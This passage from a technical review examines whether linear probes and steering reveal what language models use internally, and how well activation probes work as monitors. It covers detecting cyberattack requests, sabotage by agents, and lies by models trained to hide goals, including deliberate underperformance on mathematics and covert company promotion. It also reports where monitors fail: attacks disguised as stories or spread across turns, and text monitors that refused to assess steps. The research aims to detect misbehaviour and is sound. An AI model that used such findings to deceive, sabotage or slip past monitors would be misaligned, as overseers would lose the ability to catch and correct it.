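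Two methods can remove the remaining information about truth. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, trains a new probe on the erased vectors, erases its direction too, and repeats. In the example, the second round moves every statement to (0, 0), which also destroys the topic. LEACE, a newer method, uses the probe's weights to measure truth, then subtracts that amount along the direction in which truth shifts the vectors. For a true statement, the weights give (2 + z) − z = 2, so LEACE subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (z, z), the same as for a false statement. LEACE therefore removes truth and leaves the topic intact, apart from a constant shift of all the vectors.

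Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, applied both methods to several kinds of truth and lying. Using INLP, they found five successive perpendicular directions that each separated true from false well across all the kinds. A model that lost one could still rely on the other four, so unchanged behavior after a single erasure would not prove that the model had ignored the erased direction. Ying and colleagues checked their erasures by training new probes, which shows whether truth can still be read from the model's activations but not whether the model needs the erased directions.

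### Adding a direction

Steering tests whether a direction can influence the output. If v has length one and α is the chosen strength, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv.

One early success was a 2023 study, listed by Lee and colleagues, that shifted the output of GPT-2 XL and three other models from negative to positive sentiment. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge.

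Such results show that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. A large α can push activations to values that no text would produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) points out that a straight path can leave the region of natural activations and lead to unnatural behavior. On the circle of weekdays, for example, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the interior, where no day is represented.

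### When steering is unreliable

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's mean activations on examples with and without a behavior. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-chat. On average, the vectors made the desired answer more likely, but they made it less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

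Changing the training prompts did not improve steering. Seven kinds of prompt produced steering vectors for the same behavior whose cosine similarities were as low as 0.07, but the vectors worked about equally well on average, and mostly on the same behaviors. Braun concludes that some behaviors are hard to steer because no single direction represents them well.

Two geometric measures predicted which behaviors would be easy to steer. One is whether the differences between paired positive and negative examples point the same way. The other is the discriminability index,

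d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2),

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of the positive and negative examples onto the steering vector, and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 and a d′ of 3 to about 0.98. So d′ measures how well the steering vector would work as a probe, which means that decoding and steering are related, at least for this type of probe.

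Along the direction Braun found with logistic regression, d′ was again lower for behaviors that were hard to steer. The two groups hardly overlapped along that direction even for those behaviors, but this means little because the classifier could have separated them even with random labels. Braun fitted it to 1,000 examples with 4,096 entries each and measured the separation on those same examples.

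Newer studies confirm that the separation between the two groups predicts how well steering works. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets. It defines steerability as how fast the log-odds of the desired answer rise with α. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups.

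To find out why, they created artificial activations with a known concept direction. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, but almost no correlation with how much the features' directions overlapped. This suggests that steering fails when researchers estimate the direction badly. However, the artificial data always contained a true direction, whereas Braun suspects that some behaviors have none. Poor separation is consistent with either a bad estimate or a missing direction, and Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence is only correlational.

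The measures are already useful for choosing which layer to steer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 layers for five behaviors in three models. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ achieved a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions, and 90 to 100% in free text. But in free text, the position of a response's activations along the steering vector did not consistently show whether steering had worked on that response, so researchers still have to check individual outputs.

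A direction can also be easy to steer because of its neighbours. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a sparse-autoencoder feature they had to add to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many similar directions nearby tended to need less, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their explanation is that pushing along one direction also strengthens its neighbours, which may affect refusal too. If so, some of the effect comes from features the researcher did not mean to change. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects.

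### Activating a dormant pathway

Patching along a direction looks safer than steering because it uses only values that the model itself produces. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the source's reading along v into the base run:

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v.

Suppose we run the model on a base prompt but replace its activation's component along a direction v with the component from a source prompt. If the output changes as though the base prompt had the source prompt's value of some concept, v seems to carry that concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this inference can fail in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

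One example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and computes its output with weights (0, 2, 1). The output is always x and comes from the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no component along the third unit, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch added half of that difference to the dormant second unit, which changed the output.

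Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen. Tom passed the salt to", which it should complete with "Anna". Earlier research had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name and that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in those neurons so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name, then did the same in the residual stream.

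| What they patched at layer 8 | Fall in log-odds of the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of 100% means the two names are equally likely on average. Patching the direction in the neurons had a large effect, although patching all the neurons together slightly favoured the right name. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the model's next step. The method worked in the residual stream, where further tests confirmed that the direction encoded the name's position.

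Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how networks distribute information. They argue that even the third unit of the small network, which really carries x, would fail the test in the third row of the table. The part of its direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

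That result depends on the vector being so short. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. The part of the misleading direction that affects the output differs only in length, so that direction passes as well. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden units can swap the two roles.

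Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in GPT-2's neurons flipped at most 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right without intervention. They read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues consider an effect of 46.7% large for one component, since three like it would reliably flip the answer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply, later co-authored the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

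In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general explanation by proving that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's neurons, the rest would have to contribute roughly −8 − 47 = −55%. The model may really have two pathways that cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

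Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to training that rewards the largest possible effect. A direction trained this way, applied just before the output of a small Qwen model, changed the verdict on film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation vector. By that standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream has an inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole-vector patch.

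Dormant pathways can also hide a direction's real effect, so a model may rely on a direction and still behave normally without it. Makelov and colleagues cite a study in which normally inactive parts of a model took over when researchers disabled another part.

### Shared and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues ran the most direct test for monitoring, because it concerns truth probes that work across many situations. They separated a direction shared by all the kinds of truth they studied from directions specific to one kind, then steered Llama 3.1 8B along each of them at layer 15. They measured how much steering changed the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type on 1,024 factual questions.

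The specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while the shared direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one, so steering did not correct mistakes. The specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely. The shared direction made both answers more likely, but raised the wrong one more.

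Ying and colleagues suggest that the shared direction may be a sum of specific directions that the probe combines but the model does not. To see how this could produce their results, suppose the model uses direction a for facts and a perpendicular direction b for sycophancy, which here means giving up its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on both finds the shared direction (a + b)/√2. INLP removes that direction before it looks for specific ones, so it finds (a − b)/√2 for facts and (b − a)/√2 for sycophancy.

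Suppose that, on factual questions, a step along a raises the score by 1 and a step along b lowers it by 2. The fact direction then changes the score by (1 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.1, the shared direction by (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.7, and the sycophancy direction by about −2.1. The experiment gave the same order, in that most of the specific directions helped, the shared one did slight harm, and the sycophancy direction did more harm. In the example, a probe can read truth from the shared direction even though the model has no general code for truth.

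Alternatively, the model may use the shared direction at other layers or in other tasks. Ying and colleagues steered at a single layer and asked only factual questions. A general representation of truth might have more effect on whether a model states what it represents as true, which factual questions do not test. The steering vectors were also probe weights, which can steer poorly, as Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2-13B.

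The evidence does not settle which reading is right. A better test would be to steer the model along both types of direction, at several layers, in situations where it has a reason to lie.

### When is correlation enough?

Whether this question matters for a monitor depends on the monitor's purpose. To explain how a model reached an answer, researchers have to show that the model used the direction. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers can't tell whether the features in a feature dictionary are the model's own without looking at what the model later does with its activations. A successful intervention is not always enough, as the dormant pathway shows, so an explanation also needs a comparison with the whole activation vector and evidence about which later parts of the model read the direction.

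Editing a model also requires evidence that it uses the direction, but the test is more practical. An engineer who erases a direction for deception has to check that the model then deceives less and keeps its other abilities. Whether the model normally used that direction to deceive matters less. High probe accuracy can't replace this check, because a probe can also find a by-product that the model doesn't use, and erasing it would not change the model's behavior.

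A monitor can detect a concept by reading a by-product or a related concept, which only needs to correlate with the target in the texts being screened. The right way to check this is to test the monitor on labelled examples of those texts. The correlation may fail on unfamiliar texts. For example, a probe for likelihood would have separated true from false very well on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about Spanish words, but on the negated ones it would have ranked most true statements below false ones.

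## How well do probes work as monitors?

Two large-scale studies tested probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could detect sabotage and lies by AI agents. In both, the best probes performed nearly as well as language models that read the same text, and sometimes better, while using a small fraction of the compute.

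### From a probe to an alarm

To build a monitor, developers first fit a probe to activation vectors from labelled texts. A linear probe gives each token its own score, sⱼ = w · hⱼ, but the decision concerns the whole text, so the developers have to combine the scores. This step has the name pooling. The simplest version is an average over the n tokens:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n + b.

Finally, they choose a threshold on texts they did not use for training. When a new text scores above it, the system can block the request, alert a person or run a more careful check.

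A probe needs little extra computation because the model already computes the activation vectors. A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional vectors adds about 4,000 multiplications per token, while a second language model reading the same text would need billions. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an early monitor of this kind, a probe for strategic deception, in 2025. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes how a team of auditors adapted the method for models that might be deliberately underperforming. The auditors took pairs of true and false statements, rescaled each entry of the activation vectors to have mean 0 and variance 1, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They trained on every token of the model's answer except the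 last five, hoping to capture an intention to be dishonest more than the falsehood in the text. Later designs still train a small classifier on a frozen model, but differ in training data, pooling and number of layers.

### A short request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect harmful requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cybersecurity is a hard case because many legitimate questions, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, resemble harmful requests. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or between entire code repositories.

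Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails badly when a very long prompt contains a short harmful request. Suppose the request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and all other tokens score 0 on average. In a 100-token prompt the average is 2, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is about 0.0002, far below any useful threshold.

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, because the highest score is about 4 in both prompts. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. If the scores of harmless tokens follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about one in 740 exceeds 3. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would contain about 1,200 such tokens, so a threshold of 3 would always raise a false alarm.

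A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens and independent scores, the standard deviation of the averages falls to 0.32. A harmless window would have to be more than nine standard deviations above average to reach 3, while a window inside the harmful request would still score about 4. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the benefit is smaller.

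Attention pooling, another common design, learns to assign each token a positive weight, and the score is the weighted average. This helps with short prompts but does not remove the dilution. If each of the 50 harmful tokens has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, they make up 99.9% of the total weight in the 100-token prompt but only about 5% in the 900,000-token prompt.

The table shows how several designs performed. The "stories" column covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a narrative. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack because real attacks are very rare.

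| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention, highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
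| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in long prompts. The moving average in the second row gives half the weight to the current token and half to the previous average, so it reacts to only the last few tokens. It caught nearly all the attacks in long prompts, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Computing an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and taking the highest one fixed most of the long-prompt problem without long training examples. Training on long prompts did slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

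An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, reached a similar solution after trying about 2,500 probe designs. Both designs that the researchers examined take a maximum over tokens, although nobody had suggested it. The better one had a weighted error of 2.53%. The choice of design affected error much more than the random starting point of training did. Picking the best of 100 starting points reduced the typical probe's error by about 0.3 percentage points.

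Even with better pooling, the window probe missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories and 26% of those spread over several turns, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Consulting a language model when in doubt

A cascade combines a probe, which takes little compute, with a language model, which takes more. The probe has two thresholds. The system treats requests that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper one as harmful. It sends only the requests in between to the language model.

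Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe and sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. They also report that a cascade of this kind could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more cases to Flash eventually increased the error, so on those additional cases Flash overturned more correct probe verdicts than wrong ones.

The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because most of the error ranges overlap and the researchers identified the best cascades by comparing results on the test data. A cascade also can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because the cascade never passes it to the language model.

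Kramár and colleagues say their work informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. They tested probes only on what users send to the model and did not test whether a probe could stop a harmful answer while the model was writing it.

### Probes for lies and sabotage

Detecting a lie is harder than detecting a harmful request because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore look for knowing falsehoods, statements a model makes while believing they are false. In most of their training examples, the transcript shows what is true. For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the model then tells the user that it passed.

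The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half with a falsehood and half without. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and either a truthful or a false reply. The reply can therefore be a lie about an honest answer or an honest admission of a lie. Other transcripts come from deception games or from models instructed or pressured to lie. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

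They then tested the probes on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks, some agents also had a hidden instruction, such as transferring money to someone else while paying the user's friends. Another model identified the step at which each of these agents began the hidden task. That step and all later ones counted as sabotage, while earlier steps and all steps by honest agents counted as harmless. A probe that only detected the hidden instruction would therefore raise false alarms on the earlier steps.

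After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They used the difference between the two probe scores as the step's score. Taking the difference cancels anything that affects both scores equally, such as the topic, but the model has to process a little extra text.

The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions. On 628 system-administration and programming tasks from BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The language models could not see the agent's private reasoning or its hidden instruction, but the activations that probes read can carry information from both. The result therefore does not show that probes would beat a monitor that reads the reasoning.

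The monitors differ more at low false-alarm rates than these small differences in AUROC suggest. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps on BashArena, the probe caught 73% of one agent's sabotage steps, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the best text monitor there by AUROC, caught 35%. The researchers set both thresholds using the test data, so a deployed monitor might not achieve the same rates.

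The probes did not outperform the text monitors in every comparison. On SHADE-Arena, they had a higher AUROC for only two of the three largest agents. At a 1% false alarm rate, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more of the sabotage by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, than the best probe did (65.1% against 64.5%). Safety filters also complicated the comparison by making some commercial models refuse to assess suspicious steps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess about half of one agent's sabotage steps. The researchers scored each refusal as maximum suspicion, which improved detection but also produced false alarms.

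### How much do richer probes add?

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs, all reading six layers spread over the middle and later parts of the model. The linear design averages six linear probes, each reading a single token. The second design replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The covariance design reads all the tokens in the last exchange and also uses how their activations vary together. The last design is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and between layers.

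| Design | Parameters, for Kimi K3 | Sabotage caught, Kimi K3 | Sabotage caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra | Median AUROC, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 43,014 | 16.4% | 45.6% | 0.90 |
| Small neural network | 11.0 million | 30.5% | 39.2% | 0.89 |
| Covariance | 5.5 million | 64.5% | 29.1% | 0.90 |
| Small transformer | 8.1 million | 61.2% | 29.9% | 0.91 |

The sabotage columns show the share of steps caught on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false alarm rate. For Kimi K3, the two designs that read many tokens caught about four times as many steps as the linear design, but for Nemotron-3 Ultra, an Nvidia model, the linear design was best. On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of all four designs were within 0.05 of each other.

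A probe's accuracy on held-out examples from its own dataset did not predict how much sabotage it caught. On new FIBS examples from Nemotron-3 Ultra, the transformer probe had an AUROC of 0.9985 and the linear probes averaged 0.97, yet the linear design caught more of that model's sabotage. The richer probes may partly have learned patterns specific to the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues still recommend the designs that read many tokens, because they did much better on Kimi K3 and on a test in which a hint led models to change their answers.

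More training data helped all four designs. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 examples raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena in all 12 combinations of model and design, and the increase was clearly above zero in nine of them. When the total number of examples was fixed at 15,000 or more, adding more kinds of example made little difference.

The researchers list several limits of FIBS. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning, although most current agents reason before they act. Other models wrote almost all of the text, so the probes mostly learned from lies that the monitored model had not produced. Most situations are also simple or artificial. Different kinds of deception may have different internal directions, so success on these benchmarks does not guarantee success on others.

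### One denial, two models

Some lies can't be detected from text alone, however capable the monitor is. Suppose two models deny in identical words that they secretly promote a certain company, but only one was trained to promote it. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell which model is lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues created this situation with eight altered versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They trained a separate probe on each version's activations for FIBS, without giving it any information about the goal. When two versions denied the same goal, with their reasoning removed, the transformer probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

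Across all eight versions, the results were less consistent. The AUROC was above 90% for five, 81% and 83% for two that secretly assumed the user's gender, and only 63% for one that deliberately failed mathematics questions in English. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught between 5% and 94% of the lies, with a median of 40%.

The researchers suspect that the mathematics version did not always believe it had a hidden goal. When they put one of its deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. But a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 80% on the original conversations, so the activations contained some information about the lies that the probe had missed.

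The version trained to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, did so only with business customers and behaved like the original model with users of the free service. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials with a 2% false alarm rate, but with free users it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The low rate may be correct if the model has no such goal with free users. It also means testing a model in one context may reveal nothing about a goal it pursues in another.

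A simple baseline did about as well. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the transformer probe. The models' output probabilities thus contained much of the same information, even though the models had been trained to deny their goals. The evidence for probes is stronger on sabotage, where they caught more cases than this baseline at a 1% false-alarm rate.

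### Safe regions with flat walls

A single linear probe divides activation space with one flat boundary, which may be too simple to detect several kinds of harm at once. Suppose the first coordinate measures violence, the second measures fraud, and a text is unsafe if either exceeds 1. The points (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) are then unsafe, while (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.9) are safe. No straight line separates the unsafe points from the safe ones. Two lines can, one for each coordinate, and the safe region is where neither coordinate exceeds 1.

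Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, extend this idea to K boundaries. They define the safe region as

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K,

where f is a list of features computed from the activation vector, φₖ is a direction and ξₖ is a threshold. Each condition defines a half-space, so the safe region is a polytope, though it may extend indefinitely. Unlike the polytopes for categories such as "mammal", it is not the convex hull of any words. As a monitor, it amounts to K linear probes that raise an alarm when any one of them exceeds its threshold.

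Training needs only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". It pushes safe texts inside all the boundaries and each unsafe text outside the boundary assigned to it. Some boundaries still specialized, with one responding mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Going from one boundary to 40 raised the average classification accuracy for Ministral-8B from 76.8% to 82.5%, but many boundaries remained almost unused.

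Chen and colleagues also used the region for steering. When an activation vector was outside it, they looked for a small change that would bring it back in. This reduced the average success rate of nine types of attack on Llama-2-7B from 12.9% to 0.3%, and on Ministral-8B from 55.8% to 3.3%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed, though Ministral often produced incoherent text under attack.

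These results support using the polytope for steering more than for detection. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified texts from Llama-2-7B more accurately than the polytope did (97.3% against 91.2%), but steering with the network gave weaker protection.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether other shapes would classify texts better than a polytope. With a cone, a text is classified as unsafe if its vector, measured from the cone's tip, lies within a certain angle of the axis. If that angle is 90 degrees, the cone is a half-space. With 36 constraints of each type on Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy was 94.0% for the polytope, 95.0% for cylinders and 95.6% for cones.

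These differences in accuracy are weak evidence about the true shape of harmful content. The cone and cylinder methods rescaled every direction to length one, but the polytope method did not, and Uehara and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to this. Training also shrank 27 of the 36 cylinders to a radius of zero, which left only pairs of parallel flat walls, and opened nine of the cones into half-spaces. When the researchers used sparse-autoencoder features and trained a separate monitor for each kind of harm, two flat boundaries were enough for 12 of the 14 kinds. All of these tests used texts from the same dataset as the training texts, and none included attempts to evade the monitor.

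### When almost every case is harmless

Even a monitor with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms. If a share p of cases is bad, the monitor catches a share r of them, and it flags a share f of harmless cases, then the share of alarms that are correct is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

In the test with identical denials, the monitor caught 94% of bad cases (r) and flagged 3% of harmless ones (f). If one case in 10,000 is bad, a million cases include 100 bad ones, and a monitor with these rates catches 94 of them. It also flags 3% of the 999,900 harmless cases, which is 29,997 false alarms. Only 94 of the 30,091 alarms, or about 0.3%, are correct.

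Catching every bad case would hardly help, since it would add only six correct alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0094%, or one in 10,600. Benchmarks are often too small to measure a rate that low. For one agent, the SHADE-Arena test had 16,896 harmless steps, and a monitor with that false-alarm rate would flag one or two of them.

Agents make this harder because each task has many steps. That agent's honest SHADE-Arena runs averaged about 31 steps. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per step would produce at least one false alarm in 27% of honest runs. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make this share smaller.

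A cascade, in which a language model checks the probe's alarms, leaves fewer false alarms. Suppose the language model reviews the 30,091 alarms and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones. About 85 correct and 300 false alarms remain, so 22% are correct. The language model uses more compute than the probe, but it reads only 3% of the cases. The improvement would be smaller if the language model tends to misjudge the same harmless texts as the probe.

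## Why do probes fail on inputs unlike their training data?

The false-alarm calculations above assume that a monitor makes errors at the same rate in use as in testing. But probes are often used on texts unlike their training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, probes trained on short prompts missed attacks in very long ones. Truth is a useful concept for studying this problem because there are many kinds of true and false statements, so researchers can train a probe on one kind and test it on another.

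### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues did this in Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open-weight chat model. Their five kinds of truth are definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements. It made the false versions in several ways, such as changing a number or swapping a name, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "not".

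They also collected examples of two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lies, they first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. They then repeated each question with a message from an invented expert who favored a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its own answer to the expert's. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and expert biography, in which the expert favors the model's original answer. The model switched only 8.5% of the time.

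In expectation-inverted lies, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers count the *true* ones as lies. The label is debatable, but it separates what is true from what the user expects to hear.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on most of the existing tests in which models lie to reach a goal. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, they scored about 0.55, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it ranked most true-false pairs backwards, as expected given that the lies in its training data are true statements.

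Yet a probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each of them as the best specialised probe. A direction that works for every kind therefore exists, although most of the narrower training sets did not lead to it. (In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, as described above, steering along a shared direction slightly favored wrong answers.)

### Why a failed transfer does not prove that a common direction is missing

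In an invented example with two coordinates, true statements are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). Honest answers to the invented expert are at (1, −1) and sycophantic lies at (−1, 1). A difference-of-means probe trained only on the statements has weights proportional to (1, 1). It scores every answer to the expert as 0, because the two coordinates cancel, so it cannot tell the lies from the honest answers. Weights of (1, 0) would separate both datasets perfectly. But the statements alone give no reason to prefer those weights, because the second coordinate is unreliable only on the answers to the expert.

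*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) created this ambiguity on purpose. A prompt tells Gemma-2-9B the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded the model for telling allies the true value and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals every time. With allies, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one.

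When Jayabahu tested such a probe on rivals, it had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. A score that low means that the probe ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, as we would expect if it had learned to detect the rewarded answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

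The second group of probes had about twice as many training examples, so better labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also states the secret, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. Still, the experiment shows that a score below chance does not prove that the information is gone. Testing on more data like the training data would not have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified new ally conversations perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

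Successful transfer is equally easy to over-interpret. *Rift* (2026) trained each probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The best probes transferred perfectly, but the lies in all three subjects shared a template, so the probes may have learned the template rather than anything about deception.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes trained on identical answers that were honest or deceptive depending on the instructions. The best probe scored 0.992 on a new dataset with the same structure, but only 0.706 on role-play, where the answers themselves differ. An earlier probe for the larger Llama-3.3-70B had scored 0.964 on the role-play data, so model size may matter too.

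Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions form a spectrum, from those that work for every kind of truth to those that work for only one. To look for directions in between, they erased the information that predicts one kind of truth and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes still worked perfectly on the kind of truth they were trained on and on some others, but failed completely on the rest. A probe trained on a single kind may combine several such directions, and its accuracy on that kind does not show which ones.

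### Comparing two probes by how they score the test data

We might expect probes to transfer when their weights point in similar directions. But the ordinary cosine similarity between Ying and colleagues' probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets. That included definitional and empirical truth, where a probe trained on the first scored 0.99 on the second. They got much better predictions from the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

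cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)].

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on two datasets, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. Like the causal inner product, this formula is one choice of how to measure angles, and it gives more weight to directions along which the test data vary more. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the numerator is the covariance of the scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

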